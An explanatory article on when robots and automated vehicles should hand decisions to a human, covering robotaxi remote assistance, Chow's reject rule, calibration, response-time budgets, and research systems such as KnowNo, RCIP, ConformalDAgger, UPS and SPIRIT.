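# When robots should ask a human: escalation triggers for embodied AI with uncertain perception

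## When a robot should ask a human

An escalation trigger is a rule that makes a machine ask a human for information, approval or control. Engineers build these rules into embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through machines such as cars, drones or robot arms, because perception software makes mistakes. The software takes in camera images, radar echoes or laser measurements and returns a label, such as "pedestrian" or "plastic bag", with an estimated probability that the label is right. Usually the label is right and the machine can act on it alone. Sometimes a person looking at the same scene would do better, so the designer has to decide in advance how low the probability can fall before the machine asks a human.

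Robotaxis already ask humans for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 people on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. At that ratio, cars that called about every shadow they were unsure of would soon overwhelm the people on duty.

### From sensor to answer

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated vehicles, gives an example of a driverless car getting help from a person. The car detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over, and stops. A person elsewhere looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed.

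The car's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, interprets the sensor data and assigns its interpretation a perception confidence, say 0.7 for "solid object". If that confidence is below the threshold in the escalation trigger, the ADS sends a request over a mobile network to a pool of operators. It also needs a fallback, which is what the machine does by itself while it waits for a human, or if none answers. Here the fallback is to stop. An operator looks at the scene and replies, and the ADS checks the reply against current sensor data before the car moves. Any of these steps can fail. The ADS may assign high confidence to a wrong interpretation and never send a request. The request may also go out too late, wait in a queue, or reach an operator who misjudges the picture.

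A low score on one camera frame is only one kind of trigger. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, uses "triggers" for any circumstances beyond the system's design capabilities that can prompt a request for help. How long a problem lasts can also matter. In another of SAE International's examples, a car on a highway loses sight of the lane markings for a short stretch and keeps driving, using its map and the vehicle ahead. When the markings disappear again for longer, the system asks the person in the driver's seat to take over. A signal telling a person to take control from the automation is called a takeover request.

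If no help comes, or the trip cannot go on, the vehicle tries to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition doesn't specify where the vehicle stops, so it may be on the shoulder, at a depot, or in its current traffic lane, where it is still in some danger. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulation, lists an amendment to the United Nations rules on automated driving that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which suggests the drafters wanted a more modest term.

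### What the person may decide

The people who receive these calls can hold different powers. A machine may propose an action and wait until someone approves it. It may act while someone watches who can veto the action. Or it may only consult, as in the case of the empty bag, where the human supplies a fact and the ADS decides what to do with it. If the person does not respond, a machine that needs approval stays where it is, one that is subject to a veto carries on, and one that only consults turns to its fallback. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes this kind of consultation for Aurora's driverless trucks, which make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers a request.

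Military writers say a human is "in the loop" if they must approve an action, and "on the loop" if they can veto it. Human Rights Watch used these terms to classify weapons in 2012, and called weapons that select and attack targets without any human input "out of the loop". It also counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, because human supervision was too limited for the veto to have much effect.

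*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should give up these labels, partly because whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop depends on how one defines the loop. For example, adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. A driver who steers and sets the cruise control is in the loop if the loop is the whole task of driving, but on it, merely watching, if the loop is only the control of speed and distance. The robotaxi industry shows the same problem. In one of the letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026, Nalevanko of Zoox wrote that the company's remote staff are not "in the loop" until a vehicle sends them a request. But the ADS keeps the final decision even after the request, so by the military usage they never enter the loop. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, an agent may approve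 a plan that the car proposes, which looks like the approver's role. However, Wempe of Motional adds that the car will not carry out an approved plan if its sensors detect something in the way.

Vehicle engineers distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant human gives information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the human directly controls the steering, braking or acceleration, and can overrule the automated driving system. SAE International avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it for both. Assistance takes several forms, according to *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024). The operator can correct the car's perception, for instance by changing the properties of an object it has detected, or can help with planning by choosing among paths that the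 system suggests. For example, the operator could tell the car that an object is an empty bag, which corrects its perception, or tell it to go round the object on the left, which helps with planning. The planning answer demands more of the operator, who has to judge the space around the car as well as the object.

Britain draws the line between remote driving and remote assistance differently. BSI (2023), the British standards body, counts a distant person as driving if that person monitors the road in order to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention, even without steering. A remote supervisor who watches the road, ready to press a stop button, is therefore a remote driver in Britain, and BSI expressly excludes such interventions from remote assistance. Most American operators say they only assist. Tesla is a partial exception. Steakley of Tesla told Markey that the company's remote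 operators may take direct control as a last resort, once the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph.

### The price of asking

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Raising the system's confidence threshold reduces errors but leaves more inputs for someone else to handle. If a rejection is a fraction *c* as bad as an error, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a yes-or-no example with *c* = 0.2. The system answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and rejects in between.

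For a robot, a rejection means handing the scene to a person, and that person takes time and can be wrong. So the cost of rejecting has two parts. Let *p* be the machine's confidence, *E* the cost of acting on a wrong reading, *A* the cost of asking, and *h* the human's error rate. If the machine acts alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*E*. If it asks, it pays *A* in every case and still suffers the error in the share *h* of cases where the human gets it wrong, which makes *A* + *hE*. Asking is the cheaper course when

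(1 − *p*)*E* > *A* + *hE*.

Dividing by *E* and rearranging gives the threshold:

ask when *p* < 1 − *h* − *A*/*E*.

Suppose an error causes a loss of 1,000 units, a call to a human causes a loss of 5, and the human is wrong once in a hundred. The confidence threshold below which the robot should ask is 1 − 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.985. At a confidence of 0.95, the expected loss is 50 for acting alone and 15 for asking, so the robot should ask. At 0.99, the expected loss is 10 for acting alone and still 15 for asking, so the robot should act alone. The next table varies the inputs.

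| Cost of an error (*E*) | Cost of asking (*A*) | Human error rate (*h*) | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.895 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.940 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.850 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.98995 |

A less accurate human lowers the threshold, because a robot whose reading is 92% likely to be right gains nothing by asking a person who is right 90% of the time. A higher waiting cost, *A*, also lowers it. *A* includes the operator's wages, the passenger's delay and any danger the fallback creates, such as a sudden stop in front of a lorry. These costs vary from place to place. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies with each input, so a car could use a lower threshold on a fast road than in a car park.

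In the last row of the table, the error is a hundred times worse, but the threshold hardly moves because it can never rise above 1 − *h*. Once the robot is right more often than the person, asking the person adds errors, however severe those errors are. A designer who routes every high-stakes decision to a human to be safe is assuming that *h* is very small, and should measure it to check.

The formula simplifies in at least two ways. First, it uses a single *E*, though errors in opposite directions seldom do equal harm. Mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow may kill someone, while the reverse makes the car brake needlessly. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of Chow's rule that allows for unequal losses: reject when the expected loss reaches the cost of rejecting. If the car reads "shadow" with 0.95 confidence and an error would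 carry a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 50. That exceeds a rejection cost of 15, so the car should call a human. If it reads "pedestrian" with the same confidence and needless braking carries a loss of 20, the expected loss is 1, and the car should brake without calling.

It also treats *h* as one fixed number, which is harder to defend. A picture too blurred for the software may also be too blurred for the operator. But people know things about the world that never reached the software, and *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) explicitly models an expert with such side information. Research on "learning to defer" tries to learn from data which inputs the human handles well. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a classifier that has "defer" as an extra possible output. *Principled Approaches for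 Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) offers as a natural choice a penalty when the expert is wrong plus a fixed penalty for asking, which has the same form as *hE* + *A*. The difficulty is that training requires human answers to many scenes along with the truth about each, and few such records can exist for rare and dangerous scenes.

For vehicles that can refuse advice, *h* should count only the wrong answers that the ADS accepts. The companies say their systems reject unsafe suggestions, which would make the effective *h* smaller than the operators' own error rate, but testing is needed to determine how much smaller.

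### When the confidence is wrong

This arithmetic assumes that *p* is accurate, so it works only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. For example, nine in ten of all readings given a confidence of 0.9 should be right.

With the same threshold of 0.985, a system might report 0.99 for a certain kind of scene but be right only 95% of the time. Over 1,000 such scenes, it will make about 50 errors instead of the 10 its scores imply. Acting on each reading has an expected loss of 50, compared with 15 for a call, so the robot should ask for help. It doesn't, because 0.99 is above the threshold. This is a missed trigger. Scores that are too low do less harm because they lead to needless calls, although enough of these will delay urgent ones.

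Statisticians have long known about this weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, goes further and calls the rule inappropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as they always are on a robot.

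A robot does not need to know its exact probability of being correct, only which side of the threshold it is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps less when the threshold is 0.985, because the robot must then separate readings that fail once in a hundred from readings that fail twice. In a test on 100 examples, that is a difference of one error, which chance can easily hide. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from a collection of checked examples instead of trusting the raw score, but it also depends on the new scene resembling the old ones, and scores are often too high in scenes that do not.

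Missed triggers also make it hard to judge a fleet by how often it calls for help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose that figure, which it treats as a measure of how autonomous the vehicles are. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, says that frequent calls may be a problem for a company's costs, but that the danger lies in a vehicle that should have called and drives on "confused without realizing it". Koopman has the stronger argument on safety, because a low number of calls can come from either excellent perception or a system that fails to detect its own mistakes. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what share of the bad readings led to a call, which is much harder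 to measure.

The count is also ambiguous because a request doesn't prove that the car was stuck. McNamara of Waymo wrote to Markey that the cars send requests even when they could proceed with confidence, and that they resolve the "vast majority" themselves before an agent replies. That policy is sensible if a request the car later drops has almost no downside.

### The time budget

Even when a robot has good reason to ask a human, the answer can come too late to be useful. The time budget is the time between noticing a problem and the last moment when action can still prevent harm. For the answer to help, five steps must fit within that time: the software detects that something is unclear, the network carries the request and the reply, the request gets through the queue, the person looks and decides, and the robot begins to act on the answer.

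A car travelling at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, will reach an unclear object 50 metres ahead in 2.8 seconds. If a human takes five seconds to answer, the car will be almost 40 metres past the object by then. If the car instead brakes firmly, at 6 m/s², its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, 17.9² / (2 × 6), or about 27 metres. Detecting the object and applying the brakes might take another half a second, which adds 9 metres. The car would still stop 14 metres short of the object, so it must brake before asking a human.

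The car in this example has less than 2.8 seconds to wait for an answer. It needs 27 of its 50 metres to stop, which leaves 23 metres, or 1.3 seconds, before it must start braking. To wait five seconds for an answer and still stop in time, it would have to detect the object about 116 metres away, or about 216 metres away at 65 mph.

The network adds about 300 to 500 milliseconds to a round trip at Waymo, which puts its median one-way transmission time at 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Markey's office found one-way averages from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies that answered, with a worst case of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility, and no federal standard for these delays. The office also cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This is plausible because a car at 40 mph travels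 more than five metres in that time, so a remote driver would be steering by an outdated picture.

The network matters less for remote assistance. McNamara says the average time from request to advice, including transmission and human review, is "a matter of seconds", so most of the wait comes from the people and the queue. The queue can grow much longer than usual when many cars ask at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. McNamara also states that the requests are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time, and Wempe writes that Motional's usually occur when the car is stationary or moving very slowly. Both descriptions are consistent with a delay of seconds. Markey's office has a stronger case when it worries about stale information, because a scene can change while the operator is looking at it, and safety then depends on the car's final check before it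 moves.

Stopping first gives the robot time to ask, but it can be dangerous. A car that stops for a minute on a quiet street causes some annoyance, while on a fast road every second in the lane adds to the risk of being hit from behind, and so to *A*. Waymo has built a tool for cars that have stopped beside the shoulder of a high-speed road but not fully on it. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

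## KnowNo: a threshold set from calibration data

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, but language models often give high probabilities to wrong answers. Engineers can still use these scores if they check them on scenes where they know the right answer and set the threshold from the results. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) did this for robots that plan with a large language model. Most later work on robots that ask for help starts from their system, KnowNo, named for "know when you don't know".

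In the KnowNo paper's leading example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction fits both, and the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire, so the robot should ask which bowl the person means.

### From an instruction to a short list

KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. The language model receives a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples, and writes four different next steps, such as putting either the plastic bowl or the metal one in the microwave. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the order, and has the model answer with a single letter. Each option's score is the probability the model gives to its letter.

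Every option whose score reaches a threshold goes into a "prediction set". If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot shows them to a person, who picks one. Suppose the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl, and 0.10 to the other three options together. With a threshold of 0.17, the set contains both bowls, so the robot asks. Raising the threshold to 0.40 leaves only the plastic bowl, so the robot acts without asking.

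KnowNo scores a single letter for each option so that the option's length doesn't affect its score. A language model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, so long sentences score lower than short ones even when they describe a better plan. In one simulated test where the options varied a lot in length, the robot asked for help every time when it scored whole sentences and 79% of the time when it scored letters.

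### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. The engineers first collect *N* calibration scenes and label the right option in each. They run the model on every scene and compute a "nonconformity score", which is 1 minus the confidence the model gave to the right option. A score near 0 means that the model favoured the right answer, and a score near 1 means that it almost ruled it out. The engineers then choose the error rate they will permit, *ε*, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The cutoff *q* is the score at position

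(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up.

In a new scene, the prediction set contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*.

With 99 scenes and a permitted error of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.83, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.17. If one option has a confidence above 0.83, the others total less than 0.17, so the robot acts without asking. If the best option has 0.70, the robot asks when the second has 0.20, but acts when each of the other four has less than 0.17.

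If the new scene comes from the same source as the 99 calibration scenes, its nonconformity score is equally likely to land at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, in which case the set contains the right option. This holds even if the model is poor, but the robot will ask more often, because lower confidence in right answers raises the cutoff and lets more options into the set.

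Unlike Chow's rule, this method has no costs in it, so the designer has to weigh errors against questions when picking *ε*.

If each step of a five-step task independently had a 90% chance of including the right option, there would be only a 59% chance that all five steps included it. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences and score each sequence by its worst step, so that *ε* applies to the entire task.

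### What the guarantee covers

If the calibration scenes and the new scene are independent draws from the same distribution, the prediction set contains the right option with probability at least 1 − *ε*. Ren and colleagues extend this guarantee to task completion by assuming that the person always chooses correctly when asked and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The first assumption sets the human error rate *h* in the cost formula to zero.

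The probability is an average over scenes. If one scene in ten involves a metal bowl, a robot could leave out the right option in all of those scenes, include it in all the others, and still meet a 90% target. The guarantee does not apply to any individual scene, so a designer who cares most about metal bowls would need to calibrate on them separately.

In one kitchen scene, the robot chose correctly by luck. It was told to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers. KnowNo's set contained only the top drawer, so the robot did not ask. The person did mean the top drawer, but the instruction didn't specify which drawer, and Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the other drawer, the robot would have missed a trigger. The permitted error *ε* limits how often such misses happen overall, since every wrong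 answer given without asking counts as an error.

The true rate of including the right option also depends on which scenes happen to be chosen for calibration. With 99 scenes and a 10% permitted error, it typically varies by about three percentage points from one calibration set to another. Ren and colleagues use 400 scenes and must calibrate for about 89% to be 99% sure that the true rate reaches 85%. Labelling 400 scenes took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. That is little work for a laboratory, but it has to be repeated whenever the setting changes.

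KnowNo's guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. A new kitchen or a user who phrases requests differently can shift the model's scores, but the threshold stays fixed, and KnowNo cannot detect the shift.

### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated arm that moved blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions were vague about the object ("receptacle" for a bowl), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to the green bowl"). The researchers set a target of 85% success and ran 200 trials of each method for each kind of vagueness. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. With it, the robot asked for help in 18% of trials with vague object names, 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague numbers.

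The main alternative, Simple Set, uses the same scores but skips the calibration. It adds options from the most to the least likely until their total confidence passes the target. In the most ambiguous setting, it asked for help up to 24 percentage points more often for the same success rate. Another method, which collected the model's votes from 20 different prompts, did well at some success levels but took 20 times the computation and sometimes gave the right option no votes. The worst method had the language model list the plausible options itself, and it reached 35% success on vague positions.

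They then ran two tests on real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which the robot knew. In the other, a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away things in an office kitchen. For a fair comparison of how often each method asked for help, they tuned Simple Set until its planning success in simulation matched KnowNo's.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
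|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Most of the improvement comes from letting the robot ask at all. In the kitchen, asking raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87%, and calibration then reduced the share of cases in which the robot asked by 14 percentage points. Calibration also lets the designer choose a success rate in advance and get it, whereas Simple Set requires trial and error. When the team replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot asked in 86% of cases.

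The kitchen robot's plans met the 85% target, but it finished only 76% of its tasks because its arm carried out only about 86% of the chosen actions successfully. The rates of asking were high because the team deliberately made the scenes ambiguous, so those rates don't predict how often a household robot would interrupt its owner. The team also drew the test scenes from the same templates as the calibration scenes, so the results confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that it would work in an unfamiliar home.

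### Capping the questions as well as the errors

KnowNo limits how often the robot makes errors but not how often it asks for help. Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), introduced by Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, lets the designer limit both. It adjusts the threshold together with a "temperature", a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's scores. RCIP tries 2,000 thresholds and five temperatures on 400 calibration scenes, and keeps the combinations for which a statistical test shows, with 99% confidence, that both rates are within their limits. Sometimes no combination passes, so the designer knows before deploying the robot that this predictor cannot meet both limits.

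RCIP also avoids questions whose answers would not change what the robot does. A robot sorting groceries may be unsure whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce", but a carrot goes into the same bin either way. RCIP adds up the confidence of the intentions that lead to the same action, and asks only when more than one action remains.

In a simulation of two cars that had to choose among five narrow hallways, RCIP asked 27% of the time and KnowNo 58%, and their plans succeeded 86% and 87% of the time, respectively. In a simulated house, where a robot accompanied a person without getting in the way, RCIP reportedly never asked and KnowNo asked 58% of the time, yet both succeeded in more than 85% of cases. RCIP's result in the house is hard to explain, because a robot that never asks should do about as well as one that always follows its top prediction, and that baseline succeeded only 61%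 of the time.

The tests on real arms are more believable and show a smaller reduction in requests for help. When sorting household objects, RCIP needed help in 87% of trials and KnowNo in 98%. When two arms shared the work, the figures were 85% and 93%. Success rates were about equal. If the scenes are truly ambiguous, no threshold can remove most of the questions.

### When the expert changes

A threshold set from old calibration scenes becomes outdated if people start to want something different. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) presents ConformalDAgger, a method that keeps adjusting the threshold while the robot works. It is for robots that learn by copying an expert. The robot acts by itself, calls the expert when unsure, and later retrains on the corrections.

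The robot predicts its next movement and puts an interval around it that should contain what the expert would have done. Whenever the expert takes over, the robot can check. It updates the width of the interval, *q*, by the rule

new *q* = *q* + (*γ*/*p*)(miss − *α*),

where "miss" is 1 if the expert's movement fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, *α* is the permitted rate of misses, *γ* is a step size, and *p* is the probability of seeing the expert's action at that moment. If *α* is 0.1, a miss widens the interval by 0.9 of a step and a hit narrows it by 0.1, so the width settles where about one movement in ten falls outside. Dividing by *p* gives more weight to observations that come rarely. When the expert does nothing, *q* stays the same.

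This rule guarantees that the share of misses approaches *α* over a long enough run, whatever the data look like and however the expert changes. Unlike KnowNo's guarantee, it doesn't need new scenes to resemble old ones. But it holds only in the long run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite.

In simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to a goal, and the expert switched to another goal midway through the experiment. Under ConformalDAgger, the expert's share of the work jumped from about 20% to about 60% at the switch. Under EnsembleDAgger, which asks for help when several copies of the learned policy disagree, it stayed near 30% because the copies had all learned the old goal and still agreed. At worst, ConformalDAgger's interval missed the expert's action 40% of the time, and EnsembleDAgger's missed it every time. A real robot arm wiping marker lines off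 a whiteboard behaved similarly when its human teacher changed from straight strokes to zigzags.

When the robot started from a new position but the expert's wishes stayed the same, ConformalDAgger lost its advantage and did about as well as the other methods. This limits how much it can help a robot in an unfamiliar place, where only the scene has changed.

The robot asks when its interval is wider than a second number, *τ*, which the guarantee doesn't determine. Zhao and colleagues tested values from 0.03 to 0.21. At 0.03, the robot asked 70–80% of the time in the first episode, before anything had changed. ConformalDAgger's share of misses was fairly stable between 0.03 and 0.15, while EnsembleDAgger already failed to detect the change of goal at 0.09. At 0.18 and 0.21, ConformalDAgger could also fail to register high uncertainty, and then relied on the expert to intervene without being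 asked. They chose 0.06 because the robot then asked some questions, but not too many, in the early episodes.

So a designer still chooses the trigger by hand, though a poor choice does less damage than with the older method. The experiments also had an expert who intervened unprompted 20% of the time. Without someone to intervene, a robot whose *τ* is too high never asks for help, so it receives no corrections and its interval never widens.

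### Asking a question or asking for a correction

A person can tell a robot which bowl to use in a few words, but words help less when the robot understands the request and cannot carry it out. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) separate the two cases with a method called Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS).

The robot generates ten possible sequences of movements. A world model, a network trained to predict what the cameras will see next, predicts the outcome of each sequence. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes each outcome in words. The vision-language model then scores the descriptions against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". Conformal prediction sets the threshold as before. If only one sequence meets the threshold, the robot executes it. If several options meet it, the robot asks a question. If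 only "none of the above" meets it, the robot asks a person to take the controls and correct its movement, and later trains on the correction.

Yuan and colleagues also change how the model produces its scores. When someone says to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", the model tends to assume that the person is right-handed. UPS has it first list the possible meanings with a probability for each, and then score the outcomes under each meaning. If all ten sequences lead to the right-hand hole, the chance that the person is left-handed now counts towards "none of the above". When the model was only told to reason step by step, it treated nearly everything as ambiguous, and its rate of questions approached 100%.

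On a real arm that placed a cup in one of two bins, an earlier method without calibration took a wrong action in 40% of the trials with ambiguous instructions. UPS with questions cut that to 10% and raised success from 50% to 65%. In most of the remaining trials, it correctly reported that it could not do the task. After training on human corrections, success rose to 80%, but wrong actions also rose, to 20%, and the robot no longer asked for corrections. Each percentage is based on 20 trials, so the rise in wrong actions amounts to two trials. It is still worth watching for, because a robot's confidence may grow faster than its ability when it learns from the corrections it asks for.

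UPS also used less of people's time. In the cup task, humans controlled the robot for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% under EnsembleDAgger. Yuan and colleagues count a question as a single step of human effort, which favours a method that asks questions.

### Perception taken as given

KnowNo measures ambiguity in the plan. Its language model's only information about the kitchen is a text list of objects, and Ren and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its assumption that this text describes the scene correctly. If the list says that a metal bowl is plastic, the model may choose the bowl with high confidence, and the robot then won't ask for help.

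The sorting experiment ran into this problem when the object detector often confused dark items, such as the toy peanut butter and the meat patty. The team changed the scenes to keep those items apart. The change was reasonable for a test of planning, but it removed the cases in which uncertain perception would have mattered.

Later methods relax the assumption to different degrees. In RCIP's household sorting task, a vision-language model scored the bins from a camera image, so the calibration also reflected its mistakes in reading the image, but only the kinds present in the calibration scenes. UPS drops KnowNo's other assumption, that the robot can execute any plan it chooses, but it assumes that the world model's predictions and the written descriptions are correct. Yuan and colleagues leave uncertainty in those to future work.

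Other papers apply conformal prediction to perception. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) covers object detection and classification as well as planning, and *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) calibrates the robot's map of its surroundings. *CPNav* (2026) explains that a calibrated detector returns a set of possible labels for an object instead of a single one. A robot with such a detector could ask about the bowl because it was unsure what the bowl was made of, even if the instruction was clear.

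*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) addresses changes in the environment. Its method, OCULAR, uses camera images to calibrate with data from similar-looking places, so the robot needs no data from the new place. The guarantee covers where the robot will be after its next movement, for instance on a surface new to it, but not what the objects around it are.

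## Robots that hand over when perception is uncertain

KnowNo takes its description of the scene as given. *SPIRIT* (Lee, Balachandran et al., 2026) presents a robot whose trigger for handing over depends on perception itself. The robot is an arm with seven joints, mounted on a platform that hangs from a crane and steadies itself with propellers. It is meant for jobs such as closing valves in refineries, where a faulty valve can release dangerous substances next to a worker.

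The operator works at a distance and moves a second robot arm by hand. The arm on the platform copies the movement, and motors in the second arm reproduce the forces on the platform's arm. Software locates the valve and adds a guiding force, called a virtual fixture, that pulls the arm towards it. This speeds up the work when the software has located the valve correctly, but pulls the arm to the wrong place when it has not. SPIRIT therefore turns the virtual fixture off when the software's estimate becomes too uncertain.

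### How SPIRIT computes its uncertainty

SPIRIT uses a 3D sensor to measure points on the surfaces around the robot. A neural network then finds the rotation and shift that align these points with a digital twin, a 3D model of the site that records where the valve is. This gives the valve's position relative to the robot. Aligning a small scan with a model of the whole site is hard, so the team divided the model into four parts, one for each stage of the job.

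The network on its own gives only an answer. To find out how far to trust it, Lee and colleagues add a Gaussian process, a statistical model that judges each new scan by its similarity to the training scans. For each of the six numbers, it calculates a variance of roughly this form:

variance = variance before seeing any data − reduction due to similar training scans + noise.

The reduction is larger, and the variance smaller, when the training data contained more scans similar to the new one. If it contained none, the reduction is close to zero and the variance stays high. Two scans count as similar when a small change in the network's weights would shift its output for both in the same way.

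SPIRIT adds the six variances to get a single uncertainty, *u*. This is simple, but it adds errors in angle to errors in distance, so the choice of units affects how much each counts.

### Setting the switch

The force on the robot's arm is

force = *α* × operator's force + (1 − *α*) × guiding force.

When *u* is at or below a threshold *β*, *α* is ½ and both forces count equally. Above the threshold, *α* is 1 and the operator has full control.

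The team set *β* to an upper bound of *u* on validation data from normal working conditions. The rule therefore detects unusual scans and, unlike Chow's rule, does not weigh the harm of a mistake against the burden of handing over. If *β* is the highest of 99 values, a new scan's *u* has at most a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding it under the same conditions, by the same ranking argument as in KnowNo. This limits needless handovers but not missed triggers, because the team used no data from failures to choose *β*.

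The operator wears a mixed-reality headset that shows live video and a 3D view of the robot and its surroundings, along with the current uncertainty and the value of *α*. Sounds also signal the uncertainty. When the guiding force switches off, the operator feels its pull disappear from their hand. The operator can overrule the switch with a foot pedal.

In a car, a handover has to wait for someone to notice an alert and take the controls. Here the operator is steering the whole time, so that delay is avoided. This requires one full-time operator per robot, whereas Waymo has one for every 43 cars.

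### What happened when perception failed

The team first tested the uncertainty estimates on simulated scans, some corrupted with heavy noise. The Gaussian process gave the most reliable estimates both with and without the heavy noise. Conformal prediction did not help, probably because the version they tried gave every scan the same error margin, however bad the scan was.

Fifteen people with little or no experience of remote control then used the robot to grasp a valve that they could not see directly. An attempt failed if the participant gave up or took more than 500 seconds.

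| Perception | Mode of control | Success | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Video screen, no force feedback | 87% | 160 s |
| Working | Headset and force feedback, no guidance | 93% | 149 s |
| Working | SPIRIT | 100% | 62 s |
| Failing | Guidance always on | 40% | 335 s |
| Failing | SPIRIT | 100% | 78 s |

When perception worked, the guiding force more than halved the time, and participants reported a lower workload. When perception failed, everyone who had SPIRIT finished, while 6 of 15 finished when the guidance stayed on.

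The second comparison is less realistic than the first. To avoid breaking the robot, the team imitated a perception failure by shaking the guidance back and forth by 10 centimetres, ten times a second. A real failure might instead pull the arm steadily towards the wrong place. SPIRIT's time of 78 seconds is also puzzling, because SPIRIT with the guidance off is the same as the headset mode, which took 149 seconds. Participants may have improved with practice, or the guidance may have stayed on for part of the task.

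In separate demonstrations, the team corrupted the sensor data without warning the operator. The uncertainty rose, the guidance switched off, and the operator finished the job. But every failure was artificial. Heavy random noise makes a scan very different from the training data, which is the kind of failure a Gaussian process detects best. If someone had moved the valve since the digital twin was made, a clean scan of the surrounding pipes might still line up well with the model, and *u* could stay low.

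### When a person's help is worth having

SPIRIT's rule assumes the operator can do the job whenever the software cannot, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation. Low confidence means the robot is likely to be wrong, but a person's answer may still not help. A stuck robot may be about to free itself, and the human error rate *h* in the cost formula varies between operators.

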